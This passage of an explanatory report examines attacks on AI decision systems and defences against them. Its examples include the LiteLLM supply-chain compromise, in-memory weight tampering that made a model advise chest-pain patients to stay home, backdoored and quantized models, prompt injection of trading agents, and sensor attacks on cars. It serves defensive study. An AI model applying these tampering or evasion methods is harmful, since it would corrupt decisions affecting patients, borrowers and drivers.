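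The project traced the attack to a master key that someone at the company had mistakenly published in May, as Jensen and Wang (2026) explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed and removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key. In October, an attacker used it to enter an internal tool and steal an access token for LiteLLM's code.

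The malicious version collected passwords, cloud login details and model keys, and installed a way for the attacker to return. It was available from Python's main package site for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, Martin reports, and within four and a half hours of the release the attacker was testing stolen Amazon accounts to see which AI models the accounts could use. The download count again does not measure the number of victims, since automated systems may download the same package many times.

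*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reported that the supply-chain attack on this version of LiteLLM was the second on the software in 2026, after one in March. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that earlier malicious releases may have exposed login details from more than 2,500 organizations.

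A program in LiteLLM's position could also change the requests that pass through it or the answers that come back, which would affect every decision system that uses it. The reported malware was built to steal login details, which suggests that the attackers considered these more valuable than the ability to change requests or answers.

### Changing a model after it has loaded

*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Eclypsium, working with the chip maker Nvidia, demonstrated in October 2026. The attack was meant to change a model's answers. Before a model can answer questions, a computer copies its weights from a file into memory. Checking the file cannot detect later changes to the copy in memory.

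*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations in which researchers changed model weights remotely. In one, the model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care. Eclypsium reports that such an attack can take less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

The attacker first needs deep access to the computer. Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), says the change must come from a "sufficiently privileged component". The easiest target, according to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that strong memory protection blocks this kind of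 attack. Nvidia's reply is compatible with the demonstrations, because they show what an attacker with enough access could do and the reply concerns how to deny that access.

Earlier hardware attacks did cruder damage. In GPUHammer, an attack Eclypsium has also described, researchers flipped individual bits in a graphics processor's memory and reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. An owner would soon notice such a drop, but a model that gives bad advice only to patients with chest pain would be much harder to detect.

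Nobody has reported a real system whose decisions changed because of the weaknesses that Eclypsium demonstrated.

### Are attacks on decisions rare, or hard to see?

| Case | Shared component | Main aim | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | News service | Change decisions | $2.2 billion fall, mostly temporary |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | Price feed | Change decisions | One platform, about $110 million withdrawn |
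| Mir2k models, 2026 | Model files | Steal data and control computers | 1,946 downloads, infections unknown |
| timdedid models, 2026 | Model files | Run code | 482 downloads, victims unknown |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Software package | Steal login details | About 49,000 downloads, victims unknown |
| Eclypsium, 2026 | Computer running the model | Change answers | Demonstration only |

In the two cases where attackers changed decisions, they did so from outside by influencing what a feed reported. The attackers who tampered with files and software wanted data or control of computers. We cannot tell from a few prominent cases how common each type is, but the other incidents described so far divide the same way. Job applicants, authors and a litigant hid text in documents they were entitled to submit, and about 1% of résumés in one large collection contained such text. Attempts to influence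 automated decisions through their inputs are therefore already common in at least one field, although nobody has measured how often they succeed.

The difference is partly financial. An attacker can use a stolen password no matter whose it is, but can profit from a changed decision only by having a stake in it. Jakob knew which company's shares would fall, whereas whoever published the models on Hugging Face could not know who would download them or what decisions they would be used to make.

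An attack that changes a decision can also be harder to find than malware. Malware leaves files and network connections that security companies search for, whereas a changed decision may leave only a refused loan or a badly timed sale, which also happen without an attack. Researchers found the hidden text in résumés because they searched for it, but many organizations are not set up to search. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut down an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures.

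How much the lack of reports proves depends on the chance of detection. If investigators would detect each attack with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that they detect none of n attacks is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If each attack has a 50% chance of being detected (d), the chance that ten attacks all go unnoticed is about one in a thousand. If d is 1%, 100 attacks would all go unnoticed 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 attacks to bring that chance below 5%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the real rates are low, an absence of reports can rule out thousands of attacks but not dozens.

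The Hugging Face scan, which covered about 572,000 chat templates, is the closest thing to a systematic search. All five malicious models it found were meant to run code, which is some evidence that templates designed to bias decisions are rare on the site. But the scan might miss a template that told a model to prefer one supplier's products, because it would contain no suspicious command. The scan also could not find backdoors in a model's weights or malicious models shared privately. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, which describes another survey of templates, likewise treats the main problem as most users' limited view of the instructions their models receive, rather than proven widespread abuse.

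Attacks that alter a shared model, program or computer to change decisions are probably still rare, mainly because theft pays more reliably. This conclusion is weakest for attackers who are not trying to make money. Eclypsium warns that governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, could use hardware attacks against particular users. Such an attacker would care about specific decisions and have good reason to change only a few of them, which current monitoring would be least likely to detect.

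## Can tests of the parts tell us whether the whole is safe?

If an attack on a decision may leave no trace that anyone looks for, the owner of a system depends heavily on testing it before use. Testing the parts separately takes less work than testing the whole, and a supplier may have access only to the parts. But the results can mislead, because every part can pass while the whole system makes bad decisions, and a part can fail badly without changing any decision.

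The clearest proofs of the first problem come from research on fairness. Fairness has exact definitions, which safety in general lacks, and an attacker may well want an unfair decision, such as one that denies promotion to a rival group.

### Treating similar people similarly

A system is individually fair if it treats similar people similarly. To make this precise, researchers use a distance D(u, v) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. Two equally qualified applicants have a distance of 0. If p_u is the chance that the system says yes to person u, the system is individually fair when

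|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

for every pair of people. A hard cut-off fails this test. The lender in the first section approves an applicant who scores 600 and refuses one who scores 599, so their chances differ by 1 although the applicants are almost identical. A fair system has to use some randomness near the line.

The proofs below assume that everyone knows and accepts D. In practice, people disagree about who is similar to whom, and few organizations have written down anything like D.

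### Fair parts that combine badly

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied what happens when fair components work together. One of their cases is online advertising, where two advertisers compete for a single space. In an invented example, two people are equally qualified for a job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them 80% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for one of them, a new parent, 90% of the time and for the other 10%, which is fair if their shopping needs differ enough. The seller wins whenever both bid. The new parent then sees the job advertisement 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8), and the other person sees it 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8).

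Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen with any two tasks and any rule for breaking ties, except when the distance measures are trivial. They also give a remedy that leaves both advertisers' methods unchanged. The platform picks one advertiser at random and runs only that advertiser's bidding. If it picks each advertiser half of the time, each person has a 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement. However, the space stays empty more often.

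Unfairness can also grow when several systems do the same task. Suppose two students have a distance of 0.1, which means a fair college's chances of admitting them can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Two colleges each admit one student with a 20% chance and the other with a 30% chance, so each college is fair. But the students' chances of getting into at least one college are 36% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. With enough colleges, the gap shrinks again because both students become almost certain of a place somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento show that a fair set of colleges stays fair when another fair college joins, provided that everyone already has at least a 50% chance of a place and the new college also gives everyone at least a 50% chance.

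Comparing group averages does not avoid the problem. Suppose every member of one group has a 75% chance of a loan, while in another group half the members have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the averages are equal. If everyone applies twice, 93.75% of the first group get at least one loan but only 87.5% of the second. An auditor comparing averages would now report unfairness, although the individuals' chances have moved closer together.

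Averages can also hide harm. If a job advertiser finds that too few women see its advertisements, it can bid more for women until the gap closes. But a seller of household goods may still outbid it for new mothers, so the extra advertisements go to other women. The job advertiser may not be legally allowed to record who is a parent, and then its own audit cannot find the problem. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing single components, without understanding the whole system, cannot show whether the system is fair.

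### Two fair stages and eight equally able people

The gaps can become much larger when a later stage compares people with one another. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies a company that chooses a team and later promotes someone from it. In the paper, selection is fair if similar people have similar chances of joining the team, and the promotion rule is fair if similar members of the same team have similar chances of promotion. Neither condition compares people who join different teams.

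In an invented example, a company hires eight equally able people, four from group A and four from group B, along with twelve weaker colleagues. It forms five teams of four and promotes the best performer in each, drawing lots if there is a tie. Each of the four people from A joins three of the weaker colleagues, and the four from B form the fifth team.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
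| Teammates | Three weaker colleagues | The other three members of B |
| Chance of promotion | 100% | 25% |

The company hires all eight, and within each team, equally able people have the same chance of promotion. Yet a member of A is four times as likely to be promoted as an equally able member of B.

Always promoting the best performer does not meet the formal definition, because it gives a slightly weaker colleague no chance at all. Suppose instead that the weaker colleagues are at a distance d from the eight, and the company limits the difference in promotion chances within a team to d. A member of A then has a chance of 1/4 + 3d/4, while a member of B still has 1/4. With d = 0.6, the chances are 70% and 25%. Both stages now meet the definition exactly, but the promotion chances of equals still differ by 45 percentage points.

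Dwork and colleagues give an example with two teams of five, in which the promotion rule favours the most qualified members as far as fairness within the team allows.

| Team 1 | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Team 2 | Qualification | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | Frank | 0.8 | 57% |
| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | George | 0.6 | 36% |
| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | Julia | 0.3 | 7% |
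| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% |

Frank's chance is 22 percentage points higher than Alice's, although they are equally qualified, and George does about as well as Alice despite being clearly weaker. The gap is smaller than in the example with eight people because Alice has only one equal on her team and Frank's teammates include a fairly strong rival. The same thing happens when the company puts the weakest performers on a warning plan. Dan's risk is 60% and Ivan's is 33%, although their qualifications are the same.

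In theory, there is no limit to how unfair a whole system can be, even when each part treats people equally. Suppose a company divides everyone into groups and picks one group at random. If it picks one particular group, every member gets the top score. If it picks any other group, every member gets zero. Everyone has the same chance of selection, and everyone in the chosen group gets the same score. But two identical people can be in different groups, so that one is certain to get the top score if selected and the other is certain to get zero.

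This result depends on the later stage reacting to who else is present. According to Dwork and colleagues, unfairness grows only gradually when a person simply passes through several fair checks for the same task. Their proofs also use the same distance D at both stages, although the skills that make a good team member may differ from those that make a good manager.

### How someone could do this on purpose

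A person who controls only the team assignments could deliberately produce the result in the table. They would need to know the promotion rule, roughly how able each person is, and who belongs to which group. They would not have to interfere with hiring or promotions, and the manager who promotes the best performer on each team would be acting honestly.

They could even prove that their own step was fair. Dwork and colleagues show that someone can restrict the choice to a list of permitted teams and still find a lottery over them that gives similar people similar chances of selection. This works if similar people appear in nearly the same number of permitted teams, and if some of those teams together contain everyone exactly once. Both conditions depend only on how often people appear, not on whom they appear with, so a list of teams in which members of B rarely come first can pass. The five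 teams in the example meet both conditions, because everyone belongs to exactly one.

Several obvious audits would miss the problem, because both groups are hired at equal rates and equally strong members of the same team have equal chances of promotion. An auditor might notice that B's team is stronger than the others, but a careful attacker can prevent this by putting members of both groups on every team and pairing nearly every member of B with a slightly stronger member of A. Average team quality is then the same for both groups, but members of B still rarely win promotion.

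Comparing the final promotions of equally able people would reveal the gap, but it would take more than one round. If the five promotions were assigned at random among the eight people, all four members of A would be promoted about 7% of the time, so an auditor who saw only one round could reasonably attribute the result to chance. The same result in two independent rounds would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

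The attacker would also have a plausible excuse, because a company could produce the same pattern with good intentions. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that places talented members of a minority together so that they can support one another. Reversing the policy does not always help. If the company pays everyone on a team the same bonus, based on the team's average performance, the members of B earn more than the members of A in the example above. Whether team assignments are fair therefore depends on a rule that someone else may choose or change later.

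### Restoring the guarantee

In the example, the company could assign all twenty people to teams at random. Each of the eight would then have a 56% chance of promotion. Who faced strong rivals would still depend on luck, but equally strong candidates would have the same chance of promotion.

Dwork and colleagues generalize this idea. The designer of the first stage starts from a description of the scoring rules that the company might use later. For any two people u and v, the designer sorts the possible teams into clusters so that, within a cluster, no permitted rule can give the two people scores that differ by more than D(u, v). The selection must then give u and v similar chances of ending up in each cluster. Suppose that, among those selected, these chances differ by at most D(u, v)/2 in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of clusters. Then the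 final outcomes for u and v differ by at most D(u, v) under any permitted rule. For some families of rules, this kind of condition is also necessary.

They give methods that meet the condition for two broad kinds of rule. Under the first kind, replacing a team member with someone similar barely changes the score for that place. The company can toss a weighted coin for each person, using similar weights for similar people. If enough people get heads, it draws the team from them at random; otherwise it starts again. The second kind of rule considers only how many people of each ability level are on the team. The company can then fix the number from each level and use any fair method to choose people within it, provided that it selects similar shares of people from similar levels.

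Some scoring rules at the later stage produce unfair results with every fair selection at the first stage. Suppose three identical people, a, b and c, can work only in pairs, and the later stage gives both members of a pair the same score: 0 for a and b, 1 for a and c, and 0.5 for b and c. Fairness at the first stage requires all three pairs to be equally likely. The average scores of those selected are then 0.5 for a, 0.25 for b and 0.75 for c. Only changing the scores or the permitted pairs can correct this.

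An adversary who sets the order of the candidates can also make fair selection impossible. Dwork and Ilvento prove this for an employer who must decide on each candidate immediately, without knowing how many will come.

### Following an error through a car

In many cases from vehicle research, by contrast, an attack defeats one component and the car still drives safely. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, whose 2025 survey found that few attacks had been tried against combined sensors, also developed a way to trace a sensor error to its physical effects. They draw a graph in which each node is an attack, an error in one component, or a physical result such as a collision. Each arrow is labelled with the condition under which one node leads to the next.

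The conditions depend on a few properties of the error:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Precision | How exactly can the attacker control the error? |
| Continuity | Does it last over many camera or laser frames? |
| Intensity | Is it larger than an ordinary fault? |
| Distance | How close to the car does it appear? |

The graph also records whether the victim is moving and whether the error changes over time. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating for continuity. Object tracking can raise that rating to high, because a tracker keeps following an object when a detector briefly loses it. An error passes through sensor fusion only if the false signal outweighs the genuine ones. It causes hard braking or a collision only if it appears close to a moving car.

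Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their differences. Fifteen researchers later reviewed graphs of attacks they had published or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each aspect of correctness. Only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs contain no probabilities, so they can help establish whether a path from attack to accident exists, but not how often an attack would succeed along it.

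### When a distant phantom becomes a near one

Zhang, Luo and colleagues illustrate the method with a laser attack. An attacker can fire timed pulses at a car's laser scanner to make it register a vehicle that does not exist. The attacker could cause an accident most directly by placing this phantom just in front of the car so that it brakes hard. This is difficult within about 5 metres against modern scanners and good detection software, because a close object reflects many points and the attacker would have to imitate them all.

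The other route starts with a moving phantom further away. The tracker treats it as a real vehicle and passes its path to the prediction component, which estimates where it will be in a few seconds. If the predicted path crosses the car's own, the planner brakes hard, even though the attacker placed nothing nearby. A test of the detector alone would record only a false vehicle at a harmless distance. This case is based on reasoning rather than an experiment, and the attacker would have to keep the phantom moving convincingly over many frames.

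Other errors disappear before they can affect the final decision. Baidu's Apollo uses the prediction model that researchers have attacked only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths the paths of objects and may make no prediction for one that is hardly moving, so a published attack that makes a parked car appear to be about to pull out could fail against it. A researcher who connects a detector, a tracker and a predictor without such details may therefore overestimate the danger.

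In other cases, the later components make a small error worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues altered a recorded scene so that a detector located a nearby car correctly but labelled it as a motorcycle for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and dropped the car, along with the record of its past movement. The predictor then had too little data to forecast where the vehicle would go. In another test, a one-second delay in the laser data caused a system that combined this data with camera images to miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. These single demonstrations do not show how often such failures would occur.

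### Does a larger error cause more braking?

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced one attack through to braking. They designed patterns for the body of a vehicle that look different as another car drives past. A camera-based detector then places the vehicle slightly further to one side in each frame, and later components treat this shift as a vehicle cutting in.

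The shifts averaged only 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres over three frames, but the predicted path was wrong by about 3 metres on average. Prediction enlarges a steady drift because it extends the apparent motion into the future. If an object seems to move 0.2 metres sideways in half a second, at the same speed it would move 2.4 metres in six seconds.

The researchers connected each of three detectors to two chains of tracking, prediction and planning software. They counted an attack as successful if the car braked at 3 metres per second squared or more.

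| Vehicle with the pattern | Detector | Shift in the last frame | Hard braking, chain A | Hard braking, chain B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUV | BEVDet | 0.70 m | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| SUV | BEVDepth | 0.46 m | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SUV | FastBEV++ | 0.45 m | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Sedan | BEVDet | 0.65 m | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Sedan | BEVDepth | 0.39 m | 48.3% | 61.7% |
| Sedan | FastBEV++ | 0.48 m | 61.7% | 63.3% |

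The largest shift produced the second-lowest rate of braking in chain A, but each row covers only about 60 scenes, so some of the differences between rows may be due to chance. A further test gives stronger evidence that the size of the shift is a poor guide to braking. When Ju and colleagues stopped requiring the shift to grow steadily from frame to frame, its average size in the last frame fell by a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 metres, but the rate of hard braking in chain A fell by more than half, from 57.5% to 26.7%. Measuring only the detector's error would have missed most of that change.

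The attack succeeded in seven of the eight scenes for which the researchers had designed the pattern, which gives the paper's headline success rate of 87.5%. On other scenes, the average success rates were 55.3% and 62.2%. Even these figures reflect favourable conditions, because the researchers chose scenes where the vehicle was near the car's path and the viewing angle changed enough. They also needed full knowledge of the detector. A pattern designed for one detector shifted the result of another by at most 0.13 metres. The scenes came from recorded drives, so braking could not change what the camera captured next.

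### Letting the car react

A closed-loop test lets the system's actions affect its later inputs, as they do on a road. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to feed false perceptions directly to the software that controls a car. They ran 18,356 simulated crossings of one intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with false perceptions.

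The false perceptions multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. The original odds were only about 1 in 100, so well over nine in ten crossings with false perceptions still ended without a collision. The effect depended strongly on the details:

| False perception | Odds of a collision compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicles (all cases) | 5.20 times |
| Everything turned 25° to the right | 7.23 times |
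| Everything turned 25° to the left | No significant change |
| First crossing car hidden or invented | 6.09 times |
| Third crossing car hidden or invented | 0.24 times |
| Information 20 simulation cycles late | No significant change |
| Information 40 simulation cycles late | 3.00 times |

The apparent benefit of a false third car may be due to chance, since the researchers compared 17 settings with the normal case. The difference between leftward and rightward errors probably depends on the direction of the traffic, so the error that was harmless here could be dangerous at another intersection. A researcher who had tested only leftward errors would have concluded that the car could tolerate a wrong angle.

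Counting collisions also understates the damage, because many crossings without a collision became less safe. All 17 settings reduced the car's minimum distance from other vehicles, normally 8.62 metres, by an average of between 0.95 and 1.89 metres. The false third car reduced it by 1.43 metres, even though collisions became rarer.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked two driving models that go straight from sensor data to driving commands or a planned path. The parts of such models pass each other numbers that have no plain meaning, so a component test has little to check. The researchers disturbed the camera images and left the other sensors intact. In the worst case the driving score fell by 99%, and disturbing the images only some of the time also caused severe failures. The tests used one simulated route of 1,130 metres, so they are evidence that intact sensors do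 not always prevent severe failures, but not of how often they do.

A single score for the whole system can hide what happened. The score here is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of the route but commits both offences scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6, about the same as a car that stops safely after 34% of the route. Sahu and colleagues also recorded the individual offences and the distance from the lane centre, which can distinguish the two cases.

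### What an end-to-end test has to measure

The chance that an attack changes a decision is

P(the component fails) × P(the decision changes, given that failure).

A component test measures how often an attack deceives the component, but not how often that deception changes what the system does. Suppose one attack deceives a car's detector 90% of the time but changes the car's action in only 10% of those cases, while another deceives it 40% of the time and changes the action in 60% of those cases. The first attack changes the car's action 9% of the time and the second 24%, so the attack that looks weaker in the component test is more dangerous.

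To measure an attack's overall success rate, a tester has to run the same case with and without the attack and compare the system's actions. Otherwise, a car that would have braked anyway is counted as a successful attack. The tester also has to include the real later components, with their smoothing, limits and fallback rules, and let the system react to the results of its own actions. Recording what each component passes to the next also lets the tester find where an error grew or disappeared.

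An attack can change a system's final actions without causing harm. As with the trading agents, it can change most decisions and leave the value of an account unchanged. Near misses also matter, because a car that passes another with a metre less to spare has less protection against the next error.

When a system makes decisions about people, the tester has to compare similar people across the whole pipeline. The result depends on whom the tester counts. If the company in the earlier example kept only one of its five teams, chosen at random, an able member of A would have a 20% chance of promotion and a member of B a 5% chance. Among employees on the team that was kept, the chances would be 100% and 25%. The 15-point gap describes everyone's chances at the start, while the 75-point gap applies only to employees on the chosen team.

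Averages can also hide a difference in certainty. Dwork and colleagues imagine two employees. One always has a 70% chance of promotion after joining. The other learns on joining whether promotion is certain or impossible, with a 70% chance that it is certain. The average is the same for both, but only the second employee can plan ahead. A test that records the full range of outcomes would detect the difference.

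### Why such a test cannot cover every case

Even a simple pipeline has too many variants to test them all. Ten components with two possible versions each can form 1,024 pipelines, and each pipeline would need testing with different roads, weather or applicants. Whenever a supplier updates a component, the earlier results may no longer apply. Dwork and colleagues also object that checking a pipeline only as a whole ties the company to one fixed strategy, and that a failed test gives little guidance on which component to redesign.

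A system can pass a large number of test runs and still fail often enough to matter. If it passes n independent runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. With 18,356 runs, as many as in the intersection study, that limit is about 1 in 6,100, and a busy system could make 6,100 decisions in an hour.

The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Attackers look for exceptions, such as the one direction in which a false angle causes collisions. They may also wait until a car's position filter is uncertain, or attack an image resizer and its model together. Average failure rates are a poor guide to how often a system will fail against attackers who can choose the moment and combine weaknesses.

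Testing in simulation adds another source of error. Some of the safety violations that Tian and colleagues found in simulation did not recur with a real vehicle. Simulators can also miss real dangers, and these misses are harder to count because nobody knows where to look for them.

Testers therefore have to choose their cases, and a graph of possible error paths can help. Zhang, Luo and colleagues had three language models from 2025 draft such graphs from published papers. Between 65% and 70% of the drafts contained no errors, and most of the others contained one or two. Drafts of this quality could save experts much of the work of listing paths, but any path that neither the experts nor the models identify will remain untested.

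## Which defences work, and where must they sit?

Testing cannot cover every case, so an owner also needs defences against attacks that nobody tested for. Some defences protect a system's files, such as its models and datasets. Others check the values that components pass to one another, or limit the damage when a value is wrong.

### Signing a model

A cryptographic signature lets users check that a file comes from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since the publisher signed it. The process has three steps:

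1. The publisher runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and the function's design should make it practically impossible to create a second file with the same one.
2. The publisher lists the hashes of all the files and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has.
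3. The user checks the signature with the publisher's public key, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

The user accepts the download only if the signature is valid and each downloaded file has the same hash as the corresponding original.

The user must also know that the public key belongs to the right publisher. Sigstore, a system for signing software, confirms the signer's identity through a login service and records each signature in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. The log can help publishers discover that someone else has signed files in their name. Most of the computation goes into hashing, because models and datasets can be very large.

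Suppose a hospital downloads a skin cancer model from a research group that signs its releases. Checking the signature will reveal tampering only if the attacker changed the model after the group signed it.

| Attack | Signature check |
|---|---|
| Replacing the model on the download site after the group has signed it | Fails |
| Poisoning the training images before the group trains and signs the model | Passes |
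| Changing the weights in the computer's memory after the hospital has checked the file | Passes |

In the second case, the signature is genuine and the file is what the group released, but the model contains a backdoor that the group never noticed. A signature shows who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the model is safe. Attackers can also sign malicious models in their own names, or get a trusted system to sign for them, as happened with LiteLLM.

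The signature has to cover everything that affects the answers. A model usually comes with configuration files and a wrapper, a program that prepares its input and edits its output. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed a system's answers through these files while leaving the weights intact, so a signature on the weights alone would still have been valid. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the system runs stops changes of this kind made after signing, but developers rarely do this.

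### When users run a converted copy

People who run language models on their own computers often use quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The person who makes the copy usually does not work for the original developer. The developer can sign the original and the converter can sign the copy. Neither signature proves that the copy is a faithful conversion, so a dishonest converter can add a backdoor and sign the result.

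A user could check the copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. The original weights and any calibration data used to guide the conversion were available for up to 148 of the models, but no repository fully described the software environment.

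That environment can change the weights. To calculate a × b + c, some computers round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only at the end. When rounding to one decimal place, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.06 gives 0.5 by the first method and 0.4 by the second. These differences are much smaller in a real conversion, but they can still change some of the stored weights and therefore the hash.

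Publishers could solve much of this problem by recording a few more details. Liu and Tsai found one software setting that made the two types of computer they tested produce identical files, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they checked. They tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, using the right settings and the precision the publisher chose for each part of the model. Seven matched exactly on one type of computer and five on the other. The publisher also had to supply the calibration data, because recalculating it gave slightly different values and changed 141 of the 335 parts of one model.

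Accepting similar copies would be less safe than requiring identical ones. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary differences between computers, and their statistical test missed a targeted change. The Lazarus attack needed only seven neurons, so a backdoor can be very small.

Checking random samples saves work but has the same weakness. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is about

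1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

If one block in a thousand is altered, a user needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of detecting the change. The user needs more checks if the attacker alters fewer blocks. Even an exact match proves only that the conversion was faithful, so it can't rule out that the original model was poisoned.

### Component lists and hardware attestation

A component list names the models, datasets and software packages in a system, with their versions and suppliers. It helps the system's owner respond to attacks but does not block them. When someone discovers that a package is malicious, as with LiteLLM, an organization with accurate lists can quickly find the systems that use it. Without such lists, staff may have to search every computer.

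The lists need constant updating and will not reveal an attack that nobody has discovered. They may also omit important connections. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires a publisher to link a quantized model to the calibration data used to make it. One draft standard records the hash of the conversion program, which identifies the program but is not enough for another user to build an equivalent one.

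Hardware attestation provides evidence of what a computer has loaded. A protected part of the processor hashes the software and the model and signs the hashes with a key that the rest of the computer cannot read. Another computer compares the signed hashes with the expected ones before it sends any data. A bank that rents a server could use this to detect that someone had replaced its model.

Attestation cannot detect poisoning that took place before the bank approved the model, and it does not check whether the input is true. It may also miss weights changed in memory after the measurement, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, unless the hardware protects the memory too. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current methods must also measure the entire model again after even a minor change to its weights, and they become complicated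 when several organizations have each contributed a part.

### Checks between components

A system whose files are all genuine can still make a bad decision if it receives false data. In the loan example from the first section, an applicant with an income of 40 (in thousands) needed at least 80 for approval. A range check that rejects incomes below 0 or above 500 takes almost no resources and catches typing errors, but it accepts a false income of 80.

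A consistency check compares the claimed figure with another source. Suppose the lender gets tax records directly from the tax authority and accepts differences of up to 20%. The applicant can then claim at most 48, which is not enough, but someone with a true income of 67 can still claim 80 and get the loan. The check restricts the attack to people who are fairly close to the cut-off, much as the lane-marking check limits how far an attacker can push a car.

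If the lender reduced the permitted difference to 5%, only applicants with true incomes of about 76 or more could cheat. The lender would also flag more honest people whose pay has changed since their last tax return, and would have to pay staff to review those cases or turn good customers away.

For an agent that trades, the equivalent check is to reconcile its records against an independent ledger:

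expected holding = opening holding + purchases − sales.

One defence is a program that calculates the agent's holding from the broker's record of purchases and sales, then compares it with the holding reported to the agent. This would have exposed the false position reports in *TradeTrap*. It would have caught the forged trades only by using the broker's records, because the forgeries were in the agent's own file. It could not have caught the fake news, because the trades that followed were real. The program also has to allow for orders still in progress, which cause harmless mismatches.

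A check should examine the exact value that the next component will use. If software checks a picture before shrinking it, or an income figure before another program converts it, an attacker may be able to exploit the shrinking or the conversion.

### Why some checks add little

As with duplicate sensors, a check adds little if the attack that deceives a component also deceives the checker. Suppose each of them accepts a false report with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The chance that both accept it is

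p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 10%, this is 1% if the errors are independent and 10% if they always coincide, in which case the check adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.68, as in the study of language models' forecasts mentioned earlier, it is about 7%. Fact-checking may produce a different correlation, but the example shows how little a second, similar model might add.

An attacker can test false reports on a copy of the model and keep those it accepts. A checker that uses the same model with similar instructions will probably accept them too.

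A fixed rule outside the model can fail for the same reason. In the earlier example of repeated short selling, the agent started with $5,000 and received a false report each day that it owned ten shares. Suppose a separate program stops all trading once the account has lost 3%. On day 4, before the next sale, the agent has $7,150 in cash and owes 20 shares worth $115 each, so the account is worth $4,850 and trading should stop. But if the program uses the same false report, it adds the value of ten shares to the cash, values the account at $8,300 and lets trading continue.

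The rule needs holdings and prices from sources the attacker does not control. With such data, even a simple calculation can be a better check than a second advanced model that reads the same false report.

### Limiting what the system can do

Some defences limit the damage from an attack even if they don't recognize it. Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) warn that software may turn a model's output into a command and run it without human supervision. A program between the model and its tools can instead check each request against a list of permitted actions.

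Narrow permissions can prevent a news-reading agent from trading, and let a trading agent place orders but not withdraw money. They could have stopped a transfer like the reported theft of 55.5 ether. They would not stop a trading agent from selling shares because of a fake headline, since selling shares is part of its job. The owner also has to work out which permissions each task needs, and an agent with too few will fail at legitimate work.

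For sensitive actions, the program can ask a person for approval. The theft of calendar data through Gemini CLI depended on a setting that approved every action automatically. The approval screen should take the recipient and the amount from the request itself, because a summary written by the deceived model may be wrong. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to check, checking takes someone 100 minutes a day, and that person may start approving requests without reading them. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse.

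Fixed limits work even when nobody is watching. If an agent can transfer at most $500 at a time and $2,000 a day, an attacker who controls it completely can take no more than $2,000 a day. The $500 limit alone would not be enough, since the attacker could make 100 transfers and take $50,000. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, halts and loss limits outside the model greatly reduced the fall in the share price, though the halts sometimes interrupted normal trading.

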